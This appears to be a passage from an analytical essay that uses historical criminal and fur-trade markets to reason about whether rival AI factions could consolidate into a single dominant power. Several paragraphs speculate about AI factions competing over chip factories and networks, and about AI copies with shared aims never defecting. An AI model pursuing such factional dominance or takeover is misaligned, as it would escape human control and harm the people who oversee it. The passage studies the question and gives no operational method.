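Frequent fighting doesn't necessarily lead to one winner. Rio's gangs fought for years without any of them conquering the rest, the outcome Hirshleifer's model predicts when decisiveness is low. But nobody has measured decisiveness in these markets, and the same outcome could arise if each gang found it easier to defend its own area than to attack others. In the fur trade, Selkirk did lasting damage by capturing a single depot, but the war ended only when both companies agreed to merge.

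Territory seems to help rivals survive when each area can support itself. The PCC gained control in São Paulo through the prisons, which connected criminals from all over that city. AI factions may be more like São Paulo's dealers than Rio's gangs if they all depend on the same chip factories or networks.

The effect of outside pressure depended partly on what governments wanted. The British and Dutch governments wanted the trade to continue and offered monopolies to companies that united. Mexico's government wanted to destroy the cartels, and its attacks made fighting between and within the cartels more likely.

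Four of the seven markets ended with one dominant organization. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true share of violent markets that end this way could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. They are not a random sample, because historians are drawn to famous wars and powerful monopolies, and gangs that coexist quietly may leave few records.

All seven markets also operated under a state. The PCC relied on prisons that the state built and guarded, and the fur companies appealed to courts and Parliament. None of the winners had to overcome every other armed power, so these cases can show how one organization comes to dominate a market but not how one becomes a singleton.

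Human members also create new rivals by changing sides. The explorer Alexander Mackenzie was a North West Company partner before he bought into the XY Company in 1800 and helped it compete with his former partners. When the two companies merged, they excluded him from the new partnership because he was known as a troublemaker. If AI copies with shared aims never defected, wars and mergers could reduce the number of rival factions without defectors adding new ones.
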